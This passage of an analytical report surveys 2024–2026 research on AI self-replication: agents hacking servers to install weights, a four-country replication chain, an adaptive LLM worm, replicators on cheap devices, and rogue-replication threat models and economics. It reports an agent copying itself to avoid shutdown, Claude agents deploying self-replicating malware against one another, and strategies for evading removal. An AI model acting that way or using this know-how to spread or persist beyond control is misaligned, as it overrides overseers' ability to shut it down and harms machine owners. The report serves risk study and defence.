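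The table leaves out of the success rate any run in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate | Weights installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | Qwen's |
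| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | Its own |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | Its own |

Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, since a refusal doesn't show that the agent would have failed. The rate across all runs better measures how often the request led to a copy. For GPT-5.4, that rate is 12 out of 82, or 15%. Refusals were not a dependable safeguard, because they varied with how the researchers framed the task.

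The last column affects how to interpret the most widely reported result, Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate. Claude and GPT are closed models, so an agent running on them has no weights of its own to copy. The researchers instead put the weights of the largest Qwen model on the starting machine, and the closed models installed those. In 81% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked a server and installed this different, weaker model there, so it did not replicate itself. If that copy had then attacked another server, its success rate would have been Qwen's. Air and colleagues reasonably present the closed models' results as an estimate of what open-weight models will manage once they become as capable. The Qwen models did copy their own weights and harness, so their results are evidence of self-replication in the full sense.

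The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 because the newer model was better at moving very large files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, not because it was better at hacking. Opus 4 took complete control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29. The largest Qwen model also had trouble after gaining control. It gained control in 30 runs, but in only 12 did the helper agent it was supposed to start go on to find the model's files. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after that handover mostly to timeouts and to agents exceeding the amount of text they can process at once. They distinguish these from limits of capability, though an agent that loses track of a long job would be limited in the same way outside a laboratory.

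In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the starting machine. In a minority, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. Downloading means the agent doesn't have to transfer the weights itself, but it then depends on a platform whose operators don't know they are helping and could refuse the download.

### The chain across four countries

To test whether the copies could reproduce, the researchers saved the state of a target after a successful run and used it as the attacker against a fresh target with a different flaw. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of these second-stage runs. At a third stage, it succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Because each stage began from a saved success, the chance of completing all three in a row is lower. Multiplying these rates by the first-stage rate gives an agent and its copies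 roughly one chance in 900 with one try each, though an agent with many targets would get more tries.

The researchers then ran a chain with no saved states on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave a single prompt to an agent running on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Canada. It broke into the American machine, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started a new agent. That agent did the same to the machine in Finland, and the agent started there did the same to the machine in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened after the start. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working.

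This is a clear demonstration of a reproducing copy, made by agents that had to break into each machine. However, one completed chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate. People had also planted a flaw in each target, fitted each machine with a chip that could run the model, and arranged for the name in the prompt to lead to the next machine.

### How much the weak targets matter

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told *The Guardian* that the world was rapidly approaching a point where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* pairs this warning with an objection from an expert named O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called the process a sequence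 of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He was more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting for themselves.

Air and colleagues concede most of the factual points. Each target had a single flaw and none of a company's usual layers of defence, and each application stored login details where real ones rarely would. They reply that such flaws appear regularly in real software, and that their main contribution concerns what an agent can do *after* a break-in. They add that skill at breaking in is improving separately.

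The reply defends the finding about copying well, since weak security on a target doesn't make it any easier to set up a large model. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the whole process would work elsewhere. The targets were so easy that even Opus 4 never failed to take control, so its runs can't show how any model would have done against harder ones. The later attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports Palisade's case better because it succeeded against a real company, though exposed login details helped.

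Watkins also argues that moving the larger Qwen model, about 119 gigabytes, through a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. They add that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That median covers intrusions in general, though, and the owner of an expensive AI chip may notice much sooner that someone else is using it. For now, the scarcity of such chips may be the greater obstacle. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips, but they did not test this.

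Smaller models can run on more machines. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model ran on a single data-centre chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. However, models below 30 billion weights struggled to complete the entire process in Anthropic's tests, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

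Palisade also published a simulator that projects how fast such agents could spread. In one scenario, Opus produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets and that Palisade calls the result an upper limit. The Opus figure may be even less reliable than that description suggests, because the simulation applies a success rate from runs in which Opus installed Qwen to later generations of Opus that nobody has observed.

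### What people supplied in each test

People gave the instruction and the harness in every test below. The tests differ in what else the agent received.

| Test | Level reached | Target | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Running copy; reproducing copy when told to pass the order on | The same computer; a second one in early trials | The agent's own, in its folder |
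| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Running copy | A prepared container, with the passkey | The agent's own, in its folder |
| RepliBench, April 2025 | Parts tested separately | Supplied or simulated | Supplied |
| SOCK, September 2025 | File copy | A neighbouring container | Not copied |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026, Qwen agents | Reproducing copy | A named server that the agent had to break into | The agent's own, on the starting machine |
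| Air and colleagues, May 2026, Claude and GPT agents | Running copy of another model | A named server that the agent had to break into | Qwen's, on the starting machine |

Between 2024 and 2026, agents in these tests took over much of the work of gaining access to the target, though they still didn't have to find the target themselves. A person asked for the copy each time, so the results show only whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so unasked.

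There is a little evidence on whether agents copy themselves without being asked. In one scenario in the second Fudan study, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down. The researchers report that in some cases it then copied itself to stay in operation and pursue its goal. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given control of a cluster of computers and put under operational pressure. These attempts need not have been aimed at escape, since an agent managing a cluster might create another instance of itself for the same reason that an engineer adds a server at a busy time. Air and colleagues also report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. These results suggest that unrequested copying depends heavily on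 whether a copy would be useful for the task.

### Copies that are not exact

In the tests so far, successful copies of open-weight models had the same weights as the originals, but Hintze's experiments show that a system can reproduce without copying its weights. Hintze adjusted a small pre-trained Qwen model, with 0.6 billion weights, so that when prompted it would write out a program for making its own successor. The program had the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a new model on that text, starting from random weights. After two billion tokens of training, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the child could write out the program almost without error. However, its advantage over guessing on tests of knowledge and reasoning was only about a third of its parent's.

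Such a child can reproduce, and Hintze confirmed that the program written by a less-trained child produced a grandchild. The child would still fail the Fudan definition, because it lacks most of its parent's functions. Propagation depends on whether the child can make another child, while the harm it could do depends on its other remaining abilities. Hintze expects each generation to lose more knowledge, and concludes that large, capable models are not on this path for now.

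A lineage that only makes exact copies of its weights can spread but can't evolve, because natural selection requires differences between copies. Some of Hintze's populations reached this state on their own. Their members copied and altered their own weights, but most alterations were fatal, so the lines that survived were those in which the altering step had broken. Agents can also vary while their weights stay fixed, because the written instructions and memory in the harness can change from copy to copy.

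### Agents that copy only their instructions and memory

That possibility creates a hard case for the three levels. An agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, gets its individual character from a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that hold its instructions, a description of its personality and notes from earlier work. The weights in Palisade's larger replicas were more than two million times that size. The rest of the harness is free to download, and the agent usually uses a company's model over the internet, so it could set up another instance of itself without moving any weights. Researchers call agents that might spread this way *personality self-replicators*.

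If "the system" means the text files and the harness, such an agent could reach all three levels. The files are easy to copy, the new instance would run on a different machine and continue if someone deleted the original, and it would have everything the original had for making another copy. Later copies would inherit changes to the files, so these agents could evolve in a way that exact copies of weights can't.

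If the system includes the model, an agent that hasn't copied the model has copied only the easy part. Pan and colleagues tested open-weight models to rule out this case, in which the developer could stop the agent and its replica together. Other replicators also rely on their surroundings, as a virus relies on a cell, but the company that runs the model could cut off a thousand copies at once if it could recognise them. Recognising them would be hard, since their requests would arrive among those of millions of ordinary users.

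It seems best to count these agents as self-replicating but to note that their copies all depend on a model provider, whereas Palisade's replicas did not. This classification would change if the agent switched to an open-weight model on a machine it controlled. The same 50 kilobytes would then be part of a system that no model provider could cut off, but the new model might behave differently enough to raise doubts about whether the system was still a copy.

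### Personas that users spread

Some chatbot personas also spread as text, but people do the copying. In a long conversation, a chatbot may take on a distinctive character, with a name, a style and claims about itself. Users sometimes post the prompts or transcripts that produced it. Other people paste these into their own chatbots, and a similar persona appears. The text may include a request to pass it on.

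The persona spreads more like a chain letter than a reproducing copy, although the way one conversation leads to the next can resemble reproduction. One person has to decide that the text is worth posting, and another has to find it and use it to start a conversation. The persona can't reach a third person until somebody posts again. These users direct the process and knowingly help it, even if they are mistaken about what they are helping. The company behind the chatbot also has to keep running the model.

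The personas can still do harm even though they depend on people to spread. Users choose which ones to repost, so the versions people find most compelling may become the most common over time, whether or not they are good for anyone. But if users stopped taking part, the spread would stop, and the posted text would remain online as a file copy that couldn't start a new conversation.

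## Self-propagation across insecure machines

A chatbot persona stops spreading when people stop posting it, but a computer worm keeps spreading because each copy looks for the next machine by itself and the owners of infected machines rarely know they are hosting it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Neither worm used a language model, but one that did would need just as little human help and could also adapt its attack to each machine.

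### What a language model adds to a worm

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once owners repair the flaws those attacks exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this fixed set "encoded logic" and contrasts it with "generated logic", where a model examines each machine, produces an attack to suit it, and tries something else if the attack fails. Such a worm can still exploit any other flaws after one is repaired. The repair does protect a machine with no other weakness, but few organisations can be sure that theirs have none.

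Skilled intruders can tailor an attack to one target, but the work takes so long that they mostly save it for valuable targets. Worms reach huge numbers of machines with little effort but can't select which ones. A worm that tailors its own attacks would combine an intruder's precision with a worm's reach. Once its model runs on captured hardware, each further infection costs the attacker nothing, because the machines' owners pay for the processors and the electricity.

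Such a worm could also use new security advisories, which software makers publish so that owners can fix flaws. The worm that Guan and colleagues built drew on advisories while it ran to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Owners are often slow to act on advisories. A fix for the flaw that both WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months before either worm struck.

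### What captured machines remove

Most agents would stop working if their model provider refused their requests or their data centre operator switched off the hardware. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI filled both roles, and its agents could not have continued without its servers.

A worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines sends no requests to a model provider, so a provider can't stop it by refusing requests, limiting usage or closing an account. No single operator owns all the machines, either. The same was true of the copies in Palisade's four-country chain, except that the researchers had rented those machines and could turn them off.

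People can still interfere with the worm. The owner of an infected machine can unplug it, the internet provider can block its traffic, and in many cases the manufacturer can send it an update. Of the four kinds of help, the worm no longer needs knowing help but still relies on unwitting help and upkeep. It depends on more people than before, but they are a weaker check, because the power to refuse has passed from a few companies with security teams to many people who each control one machine, most of whom would not recognise the problem.

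Zhou and Freeman (2026) mention in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the worm could download its weights at each new machine. This would bring back some central dependence, because the worm would need the site that hosts the file, as some of Palisade's agents needed Hugging Face.

### The adaptive worm of June 2026

Guan and colleagues, mainly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, wanted to know whether one program could combine a model's reasoning with self-replication and adapt to many kinds of machine. Earlier studies had tested AI agents as intruders, or had spread prompts between AI email assistants, but had not combined the two abilities in this way. The researchers used only a model small enough for a single chip, because a worm can't carry a model that needs a data centre. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the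 model dates from 2025 and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected appliances, and gave each machine weaknesses common in real company networks. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days.

| Result per seven-day run | Average | Share of the 33 machines |
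|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | – |
| Machines on which the worm gained high-level control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 | 62% |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (at most 7) | – |

(For the machines under the worm's control, the paper gives a share of 73.8%, not 70%. That is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses, not by the 33 machines.)

The Toronto worm found it harder to gain control of a machine than to copy itself there. Once it had control, it copied itself about 88% of the time, whereas Palisade's Opus 4 took control in every run but almost never produced a working copy. Clark notes that the worm came with ready-made tools for the copying step, which probably explains much of the difference.

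Clark also gives success rates for three stages: about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating. Their product is 37%, well below the 62% of machines that the worm reached. The lower figure is presumably closer to the success rate of a single attempt. Guan and colleagues explain that when one copy of the worm failed to compromise a machine, other copies tried again with different approaches. If each attempt had a 37% chance of success, two independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 60% of cases. A worm can therefore spread widely using a model that usually fails, as long as failed attempts do little to set it back.

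The paper describes a test in which the researchers planted weaknesses on every machine, so the 62% figure does not estimate what would happen on a company's network, where some machines would offer no usable way in. The researchers also gave the worm no means of hiding and no instruction to hide, because they did not want to build something useful to criminals. This worm would therefore be easier to catch than a criminal's, which makes the result harder to apply to real conditions.

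People also contributed a good deal before the start. Small models lose track of long tasks and write faulty code, and other researchers had dismissed them as too weak for this sort of work. Guan and colleagues think the models mainly lack specialist knowledge, and they built a harness that supplies it. Every break-in therefore relied on human expertise, but people supplied it only once, beforehand, and every later copy of the worm inherited it. With that expertise built into the software, the worm no longer needs an expert to be present who could refuse to continue. The researchers have withheld much of the harness from publication and plan to let only vetted colleagues apply for access.

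The worm had "no single point of control", but only machines with a suitable chip could run the model, and infected appliances and ordinary computers relied on those machines for their reasoning. In a network with two or three such machines, defenders who found and disconnected them would leave the remaining copies unable to plan anything new.

### A model spread over fifteen television boxes

Most homes and offices have no data-centre chip for a worm to capture. Zhou and Freeman, of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, studied whether a worm needs one. They published their results on October 12, 2026, in a post about cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes.

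The researchers bought 15 of these boxes for about $55 each. They chose a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, which is far too large for one box's four gigabytes of memory, so each box ran a small piece of the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A thousand tokens (a page or two of text) would take about 43 minutes at that speed, and a job that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take three days. The researchers connected the boxes themselves and nothing replicated, so this part of the study shows only that very cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model.

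Smaller models run much faster. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a one-billion-weight Gemma model on the small computer that controls a home's lights. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the television boxes, while the computer carried on with its normal job, so an owner might never notice it. But the model passed only six of eight checks, and one of its failures was an instruction to switch on a garage light that was not on the list of devices it had just received. The four-billion-weight version did not fit in the spare memory. Six prompts on one evening are weak evidence, but they illustrate the tradeoff for a worm on cheap devices between a model that can run unnoticed on one device but makes frequent mistakes and a model that makes fewer mistakes but needs many devices and runs slowly.

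A worm also has to get its model running on hardware that nobody set up for it. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion weights did this on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. This is the clearest difference between a language model and ordinary malware, whose makers have to write a version for each type of device they expect to encounter.

### The network of eight machines

In the test that received press coverage, the researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, cut them off from the internet, and placed a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them, and get a working model running on each. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could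 do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

Five trials are very few. Four successes in five are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

The machines accepted connections without a login, so the worm did not have to break into them. Zhou and Freeman say this makes the result an upper bound on success in the real world. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The model that ended up working on the eight machines was therefore not the one that had planned the spread. In Palisade's tests of Claude, a strong model likewise installed a weaker one.

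Small models also became better at the set-up task when they left notes for the copies that came after them, a result that may matter more in the long run. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights did not change, and the improvement came entirely from a few pages of text that each copy could read. The notes gave the copies a form of inherited variation, which a line of exact copies otherwise lacks. All else being equal, the increase would mean almost twice as many new copies from the same number of attempts. However, 84% is the highest rate, so other later generations may have done worse, and a mistaken note would pass to later copies as easily as a useful one.

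### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman tracked how fast small open-weight models had been improving. They roughly estimate that, if that rate continues, models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2's score on a simplified test by the end of 2026. They write that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". A Reuters story on KSL.com and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) both reported that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of the year, which is a considerably stronger claim.

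As of early December 2026, the forecast's deadline is still some weeks away, so it can't yet have failed. It could already have come true without much notice, since checking it means rerunning the eight-machine test with each new small model. Even a clear success on that test would still rely on open logins, and it would still require the separate server unless the small model also ran on the devices it was capturing.

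A working replicator would not necessarily have much computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports the researchers' comparison with Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly off-brand television boxes. Kimwolf would have had about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. Renting 40 such chips is unremarkable for a company. A worm of this size would be a serious nuisance and very hard to clean up, but it would be poorly suited to running a frontier model or training a new one.

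### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. Nolan lists the grounds for this criticism: the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, the programs were explicitly told to spread, and the researchers had deliberately left access to the target machines open. In Kurtzer's view, the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, viewed the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

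Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this in their post. They called the result an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The disagreement is mostly over whether experiments with these limits justify a warning that mentions a timescale of months.

Kurtzer is right that the programs acted on orders, so the study is not evidence that small models are inclined to spread. The orders matter less when assessing the danger from worms. People also launch ordinary worms and decide what they will do, and WannaCry's lack of agency did not make it less harmful. A criminal could give an AI worm the same order the researchers gave theirs, and the worm would then need no further help from the criminal.

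There is also some evidence that agents resort to self-spreading programs when their tasks conflict. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes another Anthropic experiment, with three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to move a shared piece of software to a different programming language, but their objectives competed, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour that it says it has seen in real use. The malware was not a copy of Claude, so the agents weren't reproducing themselves. But self-propagation could evidently start as a tactic in a dispute over code, even if nobody intended to release a worm.

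The open logins are a bigger gap, although how big depends on the target. A company's server would normally require a password, but cheap television boxes are easier to break into, as Kimwolf's two million infections show. Those infections don't show that a program could copy a file of many gigabytes onto the boxes and get a model running there, which the small models in the study still got wrong.

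The worm that Zhou and Freeman tested relied on a separate server running GLM-5.2, and unplugging that server would have ended the copying. This seems the most damaging point against their warning that a replicator would be hard to stop because it has no central point to shut off, yet it gets less attention than the other points.

The worm in the Toronto study addresses some of these doubts because it had to break into its targets and ran its model on machines it had captured. However, at least some of those machines needed a data-centre chip. Together, the two studies cover most of what a worm on household devices would require, but neither has one program doing all of it, and small models have tended to fail at long tasks that agents can manage in pieces.

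### Growth against removal

Whether a worm lasts depends on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast people remove the copies. Zhou and Freeman expect a small-device replicator to double in number within days, and Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more to make. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the number of copies doubles every three days.

The daily growth factor is then the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so the population grows about 26% a day. If defenders remove a fraction *r* of all copies each day, the population changes by a factor of 1.26 × (1 − *r*). This factor equals 1 when *r* is about 0.21, so defenders have to remove about 21% of the copies every day to keep the population level. This is lower than the 26% growth rate because defenders are removing copies from a population that has already grown.

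| Copies removed each day | Daily change | 1,000 copies become, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | +26% | About 1,000,000 |
| 15% | +7% | About 7,800 |
| 21% | Roughly level | About 870 |
| 25% | −5.5% | About 180 |

At 15%, the number of copies still doubles, but in about ten days instead of three. At 25%, it shrinks. The defenders in the last row work only somewhat harder than those in the second, but after a month they face about one-fortieth as many copies. Near the threshold, modest improvements in either detection or the worm can determine whether the worm spreads or dies out.

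The threshold depends on the doubling time. If the population doubles every *d* days, defenders have to remove a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/*d*) each day, which is 50% for a worm that doubles daily and about 9% for one that doubles weekly. Slow growth therefore makes a worm running on television boxes easier to suppress, even if the last infected boxes might be hard to find.

Nobody knows how quickly such a worm would spread or be removed on the open internet. The Toronto worm went from one machine to about 20 in a week, doubling about every day and a half on average. But its targets all had planted weaknesses, and a worm on a network of 33 machines soon runs short of new targets. Removal rates are even more uncertain, because no one has yet had to remove a worm like this from the open internet.

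The example also treats both rates as constant, but they would change. Growth slows when the easy targets run out. A cleaned machine that keeps its old weakness can be reinfected, so removing the worm without fixing the weakness achieves less than the table suggests. One good patch can bring an ordinary worm's growth close to zero everywhere at once. The same patch might only slow a worm that looks for other ways in, and its copies could recover some of the lost growth by sharing notes.

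Defenders could also act on many machines at once. A spreading model has to send large files between devices that normally have no reason to exchange any, and Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect this and quarantine the infected customers. At one byte per weight, a 26-billion-weight model is a 26-gigabyte file, which would take almost three hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. A provider that learned to recognise such transfers could remove thousands of copies in a day, without the machines' owners having to understand what was wrong. Guan and colleagues suggest isolating parts of a network from one another, and adapting their own program to find and repair weaknesses. Clark imagines people releasing defensive agents onto the internet to work like white blood cells. Like any worm, these agents would raise a question of consent if they ran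 on other people's machines, even if their makers meant well.

Removing the last copies takes much longer than reversing growth. With 25% removed every day, a population of 1,000 takes about four months to fall to a single copy. If removal stopped then, that copy could grow back to 1,000 in 30 days. According to ABC News, Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect while preparing for "a world where they are here to stay".

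## Persistence: money, compute and shutdown

Persistence means staying in operation despite costs, faults and attempts at removal. The replication tests provide little evidence of it because they were short. The Toronto worm ran for seven days at a time, and Palisade's researchers ended their four-country chain while the last copy was still working. A working copy shows that a system can set itself up on a machine, but to still be running there a month later, the system has to pay for the machine or go unnoticed by whoever pays for it.

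### Why one copy is not enough

A chip that can run the smaller of Palisade's models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. A copy that can't pay loses the machine. A copy on a captured machine pays no rent, but it competes for the processor with the owner's programs and perhaps with other malicious software. Copies can also break down without anyone trying to remove them. A copy with a 1% chance each day of a fault it can't repair has a 50% chance of stopping within 69 days.

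Making more copies protects a system against all of these losses. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define persistence as the ability to move to or restart on other infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut the system down. Their condition for this is that the system makes copies faster than they are removed, which is also the condition for a worm to persist.

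Even when that condition holds, a small population can die out by chance. In the standard model, each copy makes new copies at a rate λ and disappears at a rate μ, independently of the others. If λ is larger than μ, a population that starts with *n* copies eventually dies out with probability (μ/λ)ⁿ. If copying is 25% faster than loss, the probability is 80% for a population that starts with one copy, about 11% for ten copies, and about 1% for twenty. Defenders who act in the first days therefore have a much better chance than those who wait. In practice, losses are not independent, because closing one payment account or fixing one flaw may stop many copies at once. Large numbers therefore give less protection than the formula implies.

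Few tests put the copies under any threat of removal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an exception, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services an agent has deployed and the evaluators check whether the agent replicates itself under that threat. This is closer to real conditions than a test that ends with the first copy, but the process only reclaims resources and doesn't learn from each removal where to look next, as a security team would.

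### METR's model of rogue replication

Pan and colleagues report that in May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a loop in which an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and then uses the copies to earn more. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes (METR, November 2024), examines how far such a loop could go.

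In one analysis, a rogue AI population might begin after someone steals or publishes the weights of a capable model. A person might then release an agent on purpose or lose control of one, or a misaligned model might escape by itself. The agents would then need income. The analysis estimates that agents with 5% of the market for one existing kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At two dollars an hour per chip, $200 million would rent about 11,000 data-centre chips for a year.

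Agents are not legal persons, which makes it harder for them to buy or rent hardware. The METR researchers doubted that sellers' checks on customers would stop them. The researchers also estimated that consumer graphics cards, which shops sell to anyone, made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running models. The agents would use each round of income to pay for more copies of themselves. To survive shutdown attempts, they would spread over many small, hidden sites. After talking to specialists, the researchers concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these hidden.

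"The Rogue Replication Threat Model" found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication, but this means only that no single stage looked impossible for a sufficiently competent agent. An agent would still have to get through all of them, and progress at one stage can make another harder, since stealing more attracts more investigators and running more chips makes the agent easier to find.

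METR nonetheless gave the threat lower priority than others. Eleven thousand chips would be a lot for a criminal, but developers train their leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands, so rogue agents would probably fall behind the models that companies run. Those companies are also giving their own models, which may be misaligned too, access to sensitive work such as AI research, and Shlegeris pointed out that these models already have the right hardware. Renting servers and keeping them running is also a fairly ordinary skill. A test for it gives a useful early sign of autonomy, but a model could pass and still be unable to do catastrophic damage. Even so, a rogue population too small to threaten governments could still be very hard to eliminate.

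Some of the model's assumptions don't fit later evidence. The model's agents mostly bought or rented their compute, whereas the worms and replicators of 2026 captured theirs. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also suggests that a rogue population might start as a by-product of a task, even if nobody releases it and no AI wants to escape.

Identity checks, however, have held up better than the METR researchers expected. No model passed them in RepliBench, and the June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still lists identity verification as a particular difficulty. That conclusion rests on earlier tests, though, and models in 2027 may pass checks that stopped those of 2025.

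The Rogue Replication Timeline, an offshoot of the better-known scenario *AI 2027*, builds on METR's line of thinking. It predicted that about 100,000 rogue AIs would be operating by November 2026, with about 70% of them earning money, mostly for the people who had released them. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of even one self-sustaining rogue population. The forecast may have overestimated what models could do by now, or how many people would want to release them.

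### Whether an agent could pay its way

Qu and colleagues state the financial condition for an agent that rents its hardware. Its expected revenue over some period has to cover its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that completes one job in five still pays for the computation in all five.

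There is little evidence that agents can meet this condition. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That comes to $1.19 an hour, slightly more than the $1 an hour they give for running one cheap model. The agent may therefore have come close to breaking even, but this is an anecdote about a single week, and the platform that paid for the posts could have stopped paying. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which a leading agent delivered acceptable work 2.5% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Qu and colleagues point out that there is still no good benchmark that measures revenue and costs together.

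The security researcher Chris Rohlf is sceptical about rogue AI in general, but he was more optimistic about honest income. In *AI Replication* (2024), he argued that an agent could earn more than enough from writing, programming and rewards for reporting software flaws to keep itself running and fine-tune its model. It probably could not earn enough to pay for the compute and data needed to train a new one. On this view, the agent would be stuck with roughly the model it started with while companies' models kept improving. It could switch to a newer open-weight model without paying for training, but it would then depend on whoever released that model.

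Competition could make honest work less profitable than Rohlf assumed. A rogue agent would compete with companies that sell the same services using similar models, legally and on a larger scale. Suppose a company spends $1.00 on computation for a piece of work, and competition drives the price down to about the same amount. An agent that pays 20% more for computation, because it can use only sellers who do few checks on their customers, would lose about 20 cents on every piece it sells. People who run profitable agents would also use their earnings to rent more chips, which would raise the price of chips for everyone.

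This argument is strongest in a mature market. While AI services still sell for well above the cost of computation, an inefficient seller can survive. A rogue agent also doesn't have to pay shareholders, taxes or research staff. Competition therefore limits the growth of a rogue population better than it prevents one from existing, because an agent needs only a few customers to keep running.

An agent running on stolen hardware has almost no server costs, so it can profit at prices that would bankrupt a competitor that pays for its servers. An agent that lives by fraud doesn't need to sell services. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would rent about 285 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour. He thinks a steady income of that size could pay for training new models.

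Crime has drawbacks that the equation leaves out. Rohlf expects it to attract police and security researchers, and an agent that loses captured machines has to keep finding new ones. Human criminals using the same models would compete with it for victims. Rohlf adds that the threat of arrest would probably not deter an AI agent. Police can still seize an agent's money and switch off its machines, however.

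He concluded in October 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model could find and exploit software flaws well enough. Models in 2026 can, so that part of his argument no longer holds, but the economic part doesn't depend on it.

Some agents already pay for part of their own upkeep. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose language-model agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Some lines of agents survived and others died out under market pressure. Such agents can run inside sealed hardware that prevents even the person who deployed them from extracting their keys. They still need others to buy the tokens and run the hardware.

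Qu and colleagues expect that early self-funding agents will often share a wallet with their developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the money. Agents that keep all their earnings would be harder to stop, but a developer has less reason to build them because owners usually want a share of the profit.

### Servers that buy more servers

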